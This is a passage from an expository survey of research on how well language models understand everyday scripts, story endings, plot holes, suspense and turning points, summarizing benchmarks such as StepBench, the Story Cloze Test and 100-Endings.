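| The story rules it out | Slower | 27.98 |

GPT-3's surprisal at the later event was about the same whether the story left out the decorations or ruled them out. Of the 24 models for which Hong and colleagues report results, only seven had reliably higher surprisal when the story ruled out the enabling event than when it mentioned it. None of those seven had reliably lower surprisal when the story omitted the event than when it ruled it out. One smaller version of GPT-3 even had higher surprisal after an omission than after a contradiction. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because a sentence denying that there are any decorations still contains the word "decorations", which makes a mention of sprinkles more likely.

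A writer who mentions buying decorations probably intends to use them, so even a perfect predictor should give sprinkles a higher probability when the story includes that sentence. That part of the result is therefore not clearly a failure. But a perfect predictor should also distinguish a story that doesn't mention decorations from one that rules them out, and these models did not. Their predictions seem to have depended more on which words appeared in the story than on what they implied.

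The experiment used only 21 stories, all in English, and with a stricter statistical correction only one model, a version of GPT-3.5, would have responded reliably to the contradictions. The experiment could not include GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, because OpenAI did not give outsiders access to its probabilities. Surprisal also measures only how probable the next words are according to a model. A model might give the sprinkles a low probability and still answer correctly if asked whether the woman had probably bought some.

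### What current models can do

Models have become much better at writing scripts since then. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages and used 7,000 of them to test whether models could write the steps. They counted a model's answer as a failure if it contained an error that would stop someone from reaching the goal. For example, one model's instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to decide whether to buy it. Performance rose steadily with model size and training. Memorization made little difference, since adding the test material to a model's training data raised its score by only about 3 points.

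Models can also apply this knowledge to an ordinary day. *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction* (2026) reports that models predicted people's next activity well without examples, and that adding examples helped only slightly. The models most likely learned to do this from their training text.

The most detailed results come from Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepBench*, who tested 12 models on 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. Because every task used the same procedures, the results show which parts of script knowledge are harder than others. These are the percentages for three of the models:

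| Task | GPT-5.6-sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole procedure without a critical error | 92.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 |
| Choose the last step from four options | 75.7 | 78.8 | 21.6 |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6 | 78.2 | 26.3 |
| Find a step that comes from another procedure | 66.5 | 71.1 | 48.0 |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0 | 58.7 | 16.0 |

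Ordering was the hardest task for the strongest model, GPT-5.6-sol, and the best result for procedures with nine or more steps was 33 percent. That is better than it sounds, because a single misplaced step makes the whole answer wrong. With nine steps, a model that got each of the eight neighboring pairs right 87 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole order right about a third of the time. Random guessing would succeed once in 362,880 attempts on average.

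The reference answers aren't perfect either. Human judges checked a sample of the procedures, and a majority accepted only 81.5 percent of them as correct. Some steps can come in either order, such as mixing the wet ingredients of a cake and mixing the dry ones. The scoring of whole procedures was more lenient because it allowed harmless changes of order. So the gap between 92 and 63 percent does not mean that GPT-5.6-sol wrote steps in the wrong order in a third of its procedures. The results were similar on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, so having seen the answers is unlikely to be the main reason for the models' scores.

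Models do less well with routines that are rarer in their training data. In *Unveiling Cultural Blind Spots*, Yari and Koto (2025) had native speakers write 100 procedures for each of China, India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan. In one example, the steps of an Iranian funeral include washing the body, wrapping it in a plain white shroud and burying it facing Mecca, while a Toraja funeral in Indonesia has a parade, a dance and the sacrifice of buffalo and pigs. They asked 31 models which step came next and took the wrong options from earlier steps in the same procedure, so recognizing the topic was not enough. The models struggled, especially in languages with little text available for training, such as Hausa. These models are older than the best ones in StepBench, and nobody seems to have run both tests on the same models, so it is unclear how much of this weakness remains.

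### Reciting a script and noticing a break

A model can recite a script without detecting when somebody departs from it. The StepBench task of finding the wrong step comes closest to testing this in text. GPT-5.6-sol could write a usable procedure 92 percent of the time, but when Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step with a plausible one from a related procedure, it found the wrong step only two times in three. Models that were better at finding wrong steps also tended to write better procedures. The gap still matters for stories because plots often start where a routine breaks down, as when the man in the restaurant finds that he has forgotten his wallet, and a model that misses the break will continue the routine as if nothing had happened.

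Knowledge of the usual order can even cause mistakes. *What Happens When* (2025) tested whether three models that can process video, versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, could put the events of a short video in order. Each video showed three to six steps of a procedure, first in the original order and then shuffled. When a model got a video right in the original order but wrong after shuffling, in many cases it had given the same answer both times, reporting the usual order instead of the one on the screen. A correct answer about an ordinary video is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the events, because it could have relied on the script alone.

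Breaks in a social routine are harder to spot, because each action can look normal by itself. In the Persian custom of taarof, a guest refuses food twice and accepts on the third offer. Someone who says "yes, please" to the first offer has broken the script, although the same reply would be polite in many other countries. According to *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026), models trained on billions of Persian words and word pieces still had trouble telling genuine taarof from a violation of it. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) describes a related test from 2025, TaarofBench, in which models were worse than people at recognizing when the custom applies. Such a model may be able to explain the three offers and still miss a guest's rudeness.

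## Can language models tell how a story should end?

The ending of a story depends on what its characters wanted and what happened to them, so choosing an ending seems a better test of plot knowledge than ordering the steps of a routine such as baking a cake. Researchers built the best-known test of this kind because they were unhappy with the narrative cloze, on which programs scored well by guessing the word "said".

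### The Story Cloze Test

In the Story Cloze Test, a program reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two possible fifth sentences. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test together with ROCStories, a collection of 49,255 five-sentence stories about everyday life. The researchers paid 932 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs, an average of 26 cents per story. Writers could choose any subject, but the story had to be realistic, have a clear beginning and end, and contain nothing irrelevant. One of the bad examples in the instructions was about a puppy who challenges a kitten to a basketball game, though the same story about two people was acceptable.

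To make the test, they showed the first four sentences of 13,500 stories to workers, who wrote a right ending and a wrong ending for each. Both endings had to include a character from the story and sound sensible on their own. Here is one item, with the story slightly shortened:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Story | Tom and Sheryl have been a couple for two years. They go to a carnival, where he wins her some stuffed bears and buys her funnel cakes. At the Ferris wheel, he gets down on one knee. |
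| Right ending | Tom asked Sheryl to marry him. |
| Wrong ending | He wiped mud off of his boot. |

Three other people then rated the story with each ending on a scale from −1 to 1. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept an item only if all three gave the right version a 1 and the wrong version a 0, which left 3,742 items, or 28 percent. People scored 100 percent on these, largely because the filter had removed the items that people disagreed about.

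The best program in 2016 chose the right ending 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for always choosing the first ending. Chambers and Jurafsky's event chains did no better than guessing, even when the program learned them from ROCStories. The chains record only a verb and the protagonist's grammatical role, so going to a homeless shelter and going to the beach are recorded the same way.

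### Choosing an ending without reading the story

A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, got 72.4 percent of the items right with a program that never saw the first four sentences. It used only the length of each ending and the short runs of words and letters in it. Wrong endings more often started with a name and ended with a noun, and they contained more negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more pronouns, adjectives and uses of "and". Each clue is weak by itself. In the carnival item, for instance, the right ending starts with a name. The program reached its score by combining the clues, using weights it had learned from items with known answers.

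These clues came from the way people had written the endings. Mostafazadeh and colleagues had asked the same person to write both endings of an item, so that differences between writers would not give the answer away. But the same person writes in a different style when spoiling a story on purpose than when continuing it sensibly. Schwartz and colleagues also tried their program on COPA, an older test of everyday reasoning whose writers were told to be brief and avoid names. The program scored only 53.2 percent there, although it also had fewer examples to learn from.

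For comparison, they trained a small language model on ROCStories and had it read the whole story. When it chose the ending with the higher probability, it was right only 55 percent of the time, partly because some sentences are more common than others whatever came before them. Dividing by the probability of the ending without the story corrects for this:

```
score(ending) = P(ending | story) / P(ending)
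```

The logarithm of this score is the pointwise mutual information between the story and the ending, the same measure that Chambers and Jurafsky used for pairs of events. Using the score raised accuracy to 67.7 percent, which was still lower than the accuracy of a method that ignored the story and looked at style. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 75.2 percent, a record at the time.

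Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, tried to remove the clues. They collected 5,000 new stories and kept each writer's own fifth sentence as the right ending. For the wrong ending, another worker changed that sentence until the story no longer made sense. The worker could not change its length by more than three words or just insert "not". On the revised test, their own style-only program fell from 71.5 to 64.4 percent. A program that ignores the story should get 50 percent, so the revision removed only some of the clues. The leading system of the time, which was designed to follow the events, mood and topic of a story, fell from 77.6 to 60.8 percent, so much of its earlier success probably came from the endings too.

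Right endings in the original test were also more cheerful on average than wrong ones. This could have favored models that tend to end their own fiction happily, but the effect seems tiny. A program that used only mood, length and sentence complexity scored 50.3 percent.

### Does the test still separate models?

Larger models soon did much better on both versions. Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, reached 90.1 percent on the original test and 82.0 percent on the revised one with a system built on BERT. They then removed or shuffled parts of the stories to find out what the system relied on:

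| What the system could read | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| The whole story and both endings | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| The story without its fourth sentence | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| The story's sentences in random order | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| The endings only | 80.6% | 69.1% |

When given only the endings, the system kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing on the original test and 60 percent on the revised one. Most of the remaining advantage came from the fourth sentence of the story. Removing any of the first three changed the score by at most half a point. In one item, a wrestling match ends in a tie, and the two possible endings are that Janet is content with the result or that she wins the first-place trophy. A reader can choose correctly from the word "tie" alone, without knowing how hard she trained.

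The order of the sentences mattered little, and Cui and colleagues concluded that their system treated them as separate clues and not as a sequence of events. People do recognize an order in these stories. When Mostafazadeh and colleagues shuffled a random sample of 50, people restored the original order in 82 percent of attempts. But both people and models can solve many of the test items without using the order, so the system's result reflects the test as much as the system.

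*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 got 83.2 percent of the original items right with no examples in its prompt. This is more impressive than a similar score from BERT, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to tell this test's right endings from its wrong ones. With 70 solved items in its prompt, GPT-3 got 87.7 percent right, though some of that gain could have come from picking up the style of the wrong endings.

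There is now almost no room for improvement in English. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) lists English scores of 96.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and 99.6 percent for GPT-4, a model from 2023, on a multilingual version of the original test. GPT-4 scored only 77.6 percent in Burmese but 93.2 percent when given English translations of the items, so its difficulty was mostly with Burmese rather than with stories. The English items have been public for years, so models may have seen some of them in training.

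The test can still distinguish between weaker systems. *GSLM2* (2026) uses a spoken version to compare models trained on recorded speech, along with an easier variant in which the wrong ending comes from a different story.

Researchers have also used the task of choosing an ending to study how models work. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models for features, or patterns of internal activity, that were stronger in more story-like texts. The smallest model was too weak to test on endings. Switching these features off in the other two made them worse at choosing endings than switching off the same number of features chosen at random. It did less harm to their answers to elementary science questions. This suggests that choosing an ending depends partly on something more specific than general ability. It is less clear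 whether that is knowledge of plots, since many of the features seemed to respond to punctuation.

A high score shows that a model can tell which outcome fits a situation, for example that a man on one knee in front of his girlfriend is probably about to propose. This takes knowledge of customs and people's goals, much of which is character or script knowledge. It takes little knowledge of how plots develop, because the filter removed items with debatable endings. In another item, Jim runs up $10,000 of credit card debt and realizes that he has been foolish. In the right ending he plans how to repay it, and in the wrong one he decides to open another credit card, though a comic novelist might well choose the second. A model that always expected people to act sensibly would do well on this item, but it would do badly on stories in which the loyal servant turns out to be a traitor.

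### Writing the missing part

Some harder tests require the model to write part of the story. In counterfactual rewriting, the model gets a story with one event changed and has to revise what follows, while leaving everything else alone. Suppose Tom and Sheryl were brother and sister. The bears and the funnel cakes could stay, but Tom would need a reason other than proposing to be on one knee, such as wiping mud off his boot. A model cannot pass by recognizing the style of a bad ending, because it is not given endings to choose from.

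*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) introduced the task with nearly 30,000 rewritten stories. Models at the time had trouble carrying a change through consistently. Girard and Piccardi (2026) report in *DTO* that large language models have since made remarkable progress, but that the task remains difficult because the necessary changes are usually small and confined to a few places. Ordinary training rewards a model for matching the whole text, most of which doesn't change, so the model can easily neglect the few words that do.

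Other researchers remove part of a story and ask a model to replace it. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) tested 20 models on 9,142 stories with missing segments. The average quality score was 3.80 out of 5 and the best was 4.02, so this test barely separates the best model from an average one. *QUIET* (2026), which leaves several connected blanks in a story, separates models more clearly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.763 out of 1 for meeting the story's constraints and GPT-3.5 scored 0.538, although GPT-3.5 was nearly perfect at choosing between two endings.

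Models do worse when they have to supply one particular event. In *Critical Confabulation* (2025), few models scored above 50 percent on 156 storylines with an event removed, though a hint about the type of event helped. A low score is hard to interpret because a model can suggest an event that fits the story but isn't what happened.

### Finding plot holes

A model that understands a plot should also notice when the plot stops making sense. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) tested this in *Finding Flawed Fictions* with continuity errors, which they define as statements whose opposite follows from the rest of the story. A famous example is Dr. Watson's war wound, which is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and his leg in another.

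The researchers used language models to put such errors into old fairy tales, myths and other short stories. One model divided a story into three acts and listed facts from the first. Another rewrote the story as if one of those facts were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, a miller might be blind in the first act but read a letter in the third. People checked the results and accepted 207 of about 300. The finished test contains these and an equal number of unaltered stories, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales that average 2,703 words.

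Models had to say whether a story contained an error and, if so, point to the sentences that clashed. These are some of the results, in percent:

| | Short stories: error or not | Short stories: error located | Long stories: error or not | Long stories: error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
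| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| English majors | 76 | 68 | not tested | not tested |

The "located" columns also count correct answers of "no error", so always answering "no error" scores about 50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the nine English majors on the short stories, but did little better than guessing on the long ones. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help. The newest model tested came out in early 2025, and today's much stronger models would probably do better.

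A model could in principle get some answers right from style here too, because all of the flawed stories and none of the unaltered ones contain passages written by a language model. It might also remember the original version of a well-known tale. Style and memory would be less helpful for identifying the two sentences that contradict each other.

People's mistakes were mostly overlooked details, whereas models often reported errors that weren't there. The models lost track of which characters were still alive and treated magic in fairy tales as a logical problem. Sometimes they reported a contradiction when a character was only bluffing or pretending to be nice. A model that makes this last mistake has trouble with the kind of character the Waluigi effect depends on, a villain who temporarily behaves well.

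Models also introduce plot holes when they summarize stories. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chased the prince when the dragon was supposed to be asleep. Sclar and colleagues' best detector found errors in 31 percent of the original tales and 45 percent of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. The detector raises false alarms, so the difference between these figures is more reliable than the figures themselves.

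A story can be free of contradictions and still end badly, for example by dropping a subplot or stopping before the hero gets home. Five-sentence stories hardly test for such flaws, because they have no room for subplots and everything the ending has to resolve is in the previous four sentences. In the Story Cloze Test, the next sentence is also always the last, so the model doesn't have to work out whether the end is near, as it would in a conversation or a novel read page by page.

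## Can a model's own predictions measure surprise and suspense?

The Story Cloze Test includes only one choice, at the end of each story, but a language model makes predictions throughout. Researchers can use the model's probabilities to measure those predictions at every sentence and compare them with what people feel as they read. If a model has learned roughly when in a story a treacherous machine turns on its master, its predictions should begin to shift before the betrayal.

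### Surprisal and entropy

Hong and colleagues used surprisal to measure how little GPT-3 expected the sprinkles in the cake story. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) takes the logarithm of the probability to base 2, which gives surprisal in bits, so that each halving of the probability adds one bit. Entropy is the average surprisal the model should expect before it sees the word:

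```
surprisal(word) = −log2 P(word | text so far)
entropy         = sum over all possible words of P(word) × surprisal(word)
```

Suppose a story has reached "The knight drew his" and a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Surprisal | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sword | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| dagger | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| breath | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.375 |
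| sketchbook | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.375 |

The entropy is 1.75 bits. It would be zero if the model gave one word a probability of 1, and 2 bits if it gave all four words equal probability.

Surprisal correlates strongly with how long people take to read a word and with the N400, an electrical response in the brain, according to *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024). But *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Oh and colleagues that surprisal from larger models matches human data less well because those models are better at predicting rare words, which presumably still slow people down.

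Surprisal is less useful for plots because it doesn't distinguish unusual wording from unexpected events. Suppose a story reads "The knight raised his sword, and the dragon". A model might give "died" a probability of 1/4 as the next word, and "expired" and "apologized" 1/512 each. The surprisal is then 2 bits for "died" and 9 bits for each of the others, even though "expired" describes the same event as "died" and only "apologized" changes the story. A twist can also be written in ordinary words, as when a trusted adviser quietly locks the door.

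One remedy is to compare longer stretches of text. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain*, had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, repeatedly continue two stories from every word. They measured how much the model's internal representation of its continuations differed from that of the real text, and averaged the result over each event. For each story, 30 listeners moved a slider to show how surprised they were. These are the correlations between the model's measure and the listeners' ratings:

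| Words predicted at a time | *Paranoia* (61 events) | *How to draw* (36 events) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.46 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

When the measure used single words, it went in the opposite direction from people's surprise in one of the two stories. It matched their surprise in both when it used 20 words, but two stories are too few to say how general this is.

### Where one event ends and the next begins

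People divide continuous experience into separate events, and a prominent theory holds that they start a new one when their predictions suddenly fail. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* gives the example of serving coffee. Knowing the situation helps us predict that the other person will pick up the cup, but that knowledge no longer helps once they have taken it.

*Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023) tested the theory with GPT-2. Participants listened to three stories and marked where one event ended and another began. Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a new word changes the model's predictions about what follows, predicted these boundaries, but surprisal did not. The word "expired" has high surprisal but changes those predictions little, whereas "Ten years later" may be a common phrase but changes almost all of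 them.

Models can also mark event boundaries when asked to. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2023), a model's divisions fell within the range of those made by individual human annotators. But surprise probably doesn't fully explain where people perceive boundaries, because they also perceive them at changes they can fully predict. A boundary also marks only that something has changed, not how important the change is to the story.

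### Surprise and suspense as changes in belief

Three economists proposed definitions that deal with outcomes directly. For Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, surprise is how far an audience's belief has just moved, and suspense is how far the audience expects it to move next:

```
surprise = sum over outcomes of (belief now − belief before)²
suspense = expected value of the sum over outcomes of (next belief − belief now)²
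```

Suppose a reader gives the hero a 0.5 chance of survival. If the next scene will send this belief to either 0.9 or 0.1, the expected squared change is 0.4², or 0.16. If the scene can only move it to 0.55 or 0.45, the expected squared change is 0.05², or 0.0025. The hero's fate is equally uncertain in both cases, but the first scene has 64 times as much suspense. (Counting the hero's death as a second outcome doubles both figures. Ely and colleagues' basic version then takes the square root, which reduces the ratio to 8.)

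Suppose the reader is 90 percent sure that the hero will live, and the next scene will settle it. The expected squared change in the reader's belief is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. The actual squared change is 0.01 if the hero lives and 0.81 if he dies. Suspense is the same in both cases because the reader feels it before the outcome, while surprise depends on which outcome occurs.

The theory assumes that readers' beliefs are right on average. If the clues make a reader 90 percent sure that the butler did it, nine out of ten such books must end with a guilty butler. An author who always added a final twist would teach readers to ignore the clues. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) objects that a well-crafted mystery misleads its readers, which it could not do if their beliefs were right on average. Readers who are right on average can still be wrong about a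 particular book, but the objection holds if misleading clues are normal in mysteries and readers keep believing them.

Under these assumptions, Ely and colleagues worked out how an author can create the most suspense. The outcome should stay open until the end, and the possible twists should become larger and less likely as the story goes on. A betrayal in the last chapter by a servant who has always seemed loyal fits this pattern. Revealing everything at once, as a spoiler does, produces the least suspense and surprise.

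People's feelings seem to follow the definition, at least in simple games. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (Li, Bramley and Gureckis, 2021) tested it with a task based on blackjack and found that it explained when players felt suspense. The outcomes and their probabilities are known in a card game, but somebody has to decide what the possible outcomes of a story are.

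### A model that expects the next sentence

*Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (Wilmot and Keller, 2020) avoided this problem by looking only one sentence ahead. The model has three levels. GPT, an early language model, turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers). A second network combines the word vectors into one for the sentence, and a third reads the sentence vectors in order, so its output reflects the story so far. Wilmot and Keller trained the model on about 300,000 amateur stories from the forum Reddit, partly by having it pick the true next sentence from a pool that included other sentences from the same story. It picked correctly 54 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for guessing.

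At each point, the model also generated 100 possible next sentences. Wilmot and Keller used these sentences to calculate two measures based on probabilities, which they named after the psycholinguist John Hale, and two based on distances between vectors, which they named after Ely.

For comparison, five people read each of 200 stories one sentence at a time and said whether dramatic tension had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Wilmot and Keller added up these judgments to get a curve for each reader. The last column shows how well each measure ranked the sentences of a story by suspense, as a correlation with individual readers on the 100 test stories:

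| Measure | How they calculated it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hale surprise | −log P(current sentence) | 0.50 |
| Hale uncertainty reduction | Entropy over next sentences before the current one, minus the entropy after it | 0.05 |
| Ely surprise | Distance between the previous vector and the current one | 0.50 |
| Ely uncertainty reduction | Average distance from the current vector to the possible next ones, weighted by their probabilities | 0.71 |
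| Another human reader | The same judgments by a different person | 0.71 |

The best measure is a version of Ely's suspense, although its name suggests otherwise. Its scores matched readers' judgments as closely as those judgments matched one another. Measures that only compared the words of neighboring sentences had correlations close to zero on a separate set of stories.

This result is impressive, but summing readers' judgments into curves may have raised the correlation. Readers reported an increase in tension for 38 percent of sentences and a decrease for only 12 percent, so the curves mostly climb until near the end. Any measure that tends to rise during a story would match them fairly well, even if it missed every local rise and fall. No baseline used only the sentence's position in the story, so we can't tell how much of the 0.71 comes from this trend. The result also depended on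 the model's design. On the stories used for choosing a version, the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.16 with a different type of network, and to 0.49 when the model looked two sentences ahead.

The vectors also don't represent beliefs about the ending, so if the story moves from a castle to a ship, the vector may change a lot while the hero's chances stay the same. Wilmot and Keller also used their measures to look for turning points, events that change the direction of a plot, in film synopses. Their best measure came about as close to the turning points as a rule that ignored the text and placed them where screenwriting theory recommends.

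### A hundred guesses at the ending

Asking a model to predict the ending itself comes closer to what Ely and colleagues had in mind. There is some evidence that the same passages are hard for both models and people to predict. Underwood (2024), in *Can language models predict the next twist in a story*, predicted what would happen after 51 passages from two unfamiliar novels and compared those predictions with a model's. The accuracy of the two sets correlated at 0.41, though Underwood was the only human reader.

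Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, turned this idea into a measure called 100-Endings. It works like this:

1. Give a model, Qwen3-32B, the first part of a story, starting at about 10 percent of the text.
2. Have it describe how the story will end 100 separate times, with a setting that makes its answers more varied.
3. Have a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, judge whether each predicted ending matches the real remainder of the story.
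4. Record the share that don't match, which Sui and colleagues call the no-rate.
5. Add more sentences and repeat, up to 99 percent of the text.

A no-rate of 0.85 means 85 of the 100 predictions missed. Sui and colleagues take a high no-rate as a sign of narrative tension.

In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", for example, a married man walks a woman home and goes up to her apartment. With 91 percent of the story revealed, the no-rate was still 0.45. In one of the rejected endings he pulls her toward him, but in Updike's story they part without an affair.

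Sui and colleagues compared 261 stories from *The New Yorker* with two collections of amateur fiction and with 320 stories by the ten models that led EQ-Bench, a creative writing benchmark. On EQ-Bench, a version of Claude grades stories on 22 criteria. The table also shows how much of each peak in the no-rate survived over the next ten positions, and how often the curve sharply reversed direction:

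| Stories | Average no-rate | No-rate in the last fifth | Share of peak kept | Sharp reversals | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% | 20% | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% | 13% | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% | 17% | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% | 11% | 81.9 |

The models' stories scored higher than *The New Yorker*'s on EQ-Bench but were the easiest to predict. In the last fifth of a model's story, nearly four out of five predicted endings matched, compared with two out of five for *The New Yorker*. This fits with how models tend to settle a story's conflicts early. About two thirds of the way through a romance by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a bookshop owner invites a famous actor to have tea in the back room. The no-rate then dropped to 0.29 and stayed low.

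The problem shrank when Sui and colleagues had models first write a detailed plan of what each scene should reveal or hold back. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average no-rate rose from 0.606 to 0.749, and its no-rate in the last fifth rose from 0.137 to 0.340. Late no-rates also rose for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The planned stories were still more predictable near the end than *The New Yorker*'s, but the models could evidently delay a resolution better than they did in their unplanned stories. All three models have since been superseded.

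### What the hundred guesses measure

Part of the late gap comes from length. *The New Yorker*'s stories averaged 3,365 words and the models' 1,367, and longer stories tended to have higher late no-rates. Among stories of about 1,100 to 1,800 words, the no-rates in the last fifth were 0.325 for *The New Yorker* and 0.222 for the models, a much smaller gap than in the table. *The New Yorker*'s rate was still higher in every length group. Sui and colleagues found that genre explained little of the variation within the magazine's stories.

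The no-rate also differs from uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts all 100 times that the king's adviser is loyal, and he turns out to be a traitor. The no-rate is 1, although the predictions all agree. A reader with the same expectations would be very surprised at the end but would feel no suspense about the adviser before then. When Sui and colleagues had two other models rate the variety of the predicted endings, both gave *The New Yorker*'s stories and the models' stories almost the same score. Qwen seems to have been wrong more often about *The New Yorker*'s endings without being noticeably less certain of them. The five-point rating scale was coarse, but the ratings suggest that the no-rate captures how unusual an ending is at least as much as how open it seems.

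A high no-rate can also stay nearly constant. Lyudmila Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl" averaged 0.925 with hardly any sharp reversals, while Joy Williams's "The Fellow" averaged only 0.403 but had many. By Ely's definitions, suspense and surprise require beliefs to change, so a story whose ending stays equally unpredictable throughout may have little of either. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that unpredictability is not enough for tension, since an incoherent story is unpredictable too.

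They do hold that unpredictability is necessary for suspense, which is more doubtful. Audiences of *Romeo and Juliet* learn in the prologue that the lovers will die, yet they still feel suspense. Wilmot and Keller call this the paradox of suspense and cite an experiment by Delatorre and colleagues as evidence that readers still feel suspense on a second reading. The same experiment found that giving the ending away reduced suspense, so unpredictability seems to contribute to suspense without being required for it.

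The judge is another weak point. Sui and colleagues say it followed a strict standard under which similar themes were not enough. But their printed instructions told it to accept an ending if the characters, the type of events or the emotional arc matched, and to reject it only if the outcome was fundamentally different. Three human annotators used the strict standard to label 600 predicted endings from six stories. When the two annotators who saw an ending agreed, the judge gave the same answer 68 percent of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. In the last third of the stories, where the measured differences are largest, the annotators agreed with one another much better than the judge agreed with them. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones in these six stories turned a slight advantage for the planned stories into a disadvantage.

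Five humanities scholars also rated how well the same six stories held tension. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the no-rate, but with so few stories, this could be chance (p = 0.16). All six were written by models, so the test gives little evidence about whether the measure works for stories in *The New Yorker*. Sui and colleagues also limit the measure to stories of up to 5,000 words, because almost any prediction of a novel's ending from its first chapter would be wrong.

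### Does the model understand suspense?

Locating suspense from probabilities doesn't require understanding. To plot the drama of two tennis matches, Ely and colleagues used a simple formula that assumes the server wins each point with a probability of 0.64. It picks out the exciting moments from the score alone. They also note that there is little scope for suspense when the audience doesn't care who wins, but neither a formula nor a language model needs a preference about the outcome to calculate suspense. So it is useful to ask whether the model's predictions depend on the plot or on words that usually accompany exciting scenes.

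Wilmot and Keller suspected that their own model relied on suspenseful words, and suggested testing this by reordering sentences or hiding those words. In *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?*, Matlin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tried something similar. They repeated four psychological experiments with language models in place of people and asked the models to rate suspense directly. Like people, the models rated every passage from a James Bond novel as suspenseful, but a model that rated every text as suspenseful would have done just as well. On the other stories, the models' ratings usually rose and fell when people's did, but they were much less reliable at the points where suspense switched between rising and falling.

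Matlin and colleagues then altered the stories in 11 ways, including shuffling the sentences, swapping words, replacing words with their opposites and encoding the text with a simple cipher. Most changes moved the average rating by less than a point, and they concluded that models don't process suspense as people do. But they didn't have people read the altered stories, and only assumed that people's ratings would fall. A model that can decode the cipher should give the same rating as before, and a person might also call a shuffled Bond passage suspenseful if it still contained a gun and a locked door.

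Their comparison with real human ratings is better evidence. Models most often missed suspense when it came only from earlier events in the story. Prompting them to consider the storyline so far made no significant difference. The newest model in the experiment was DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, so current models may do better.

The 100-Endings method could test this without asking for ratings. Researchers could shuffle the first half of a story, or remove an early scene that matters only later, and see whether the predicted endings get worse. If they didn't, the model would be relying mostly on the kinds of people and things in the story and little on its knowledge of the plot.

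## Can models find turning points and Propp's functions in a plot?

To save a betrayal for the right moment in a story, a model has to identify which event commits the hero to a goal, which is the worst setback and which settles the conflict. Researchers have tested this by giving models complete plots and asking them to label the parts, using schemes from screenwriting manuals and folklore.

### Five turning points

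Screenwriters often divide a film into six acts, from a setup that introduces the characters to an aftermath that follows the climax. Five turning points separate the acts, and each sends the plot in a new direction. Papalampidi, Keller and Lapata (2019), in *Movie Plot Analysis via Turning Point Identification*, took this scheme from a practical guide for screenwriters and tested whether a program could find the turning points. The table lists the turning points in Charles Perrault's version of "Cinderella", based on their definitions. The last two columns show how far into the story each event should occur according to screenwriting theory, and where annotators found it on average in summaries of real films.

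| Turning point | Definition | In "Cinderella" | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | An event that follows the introduction of the setting and main characters | The prince announces a ball | 10% | 11% |
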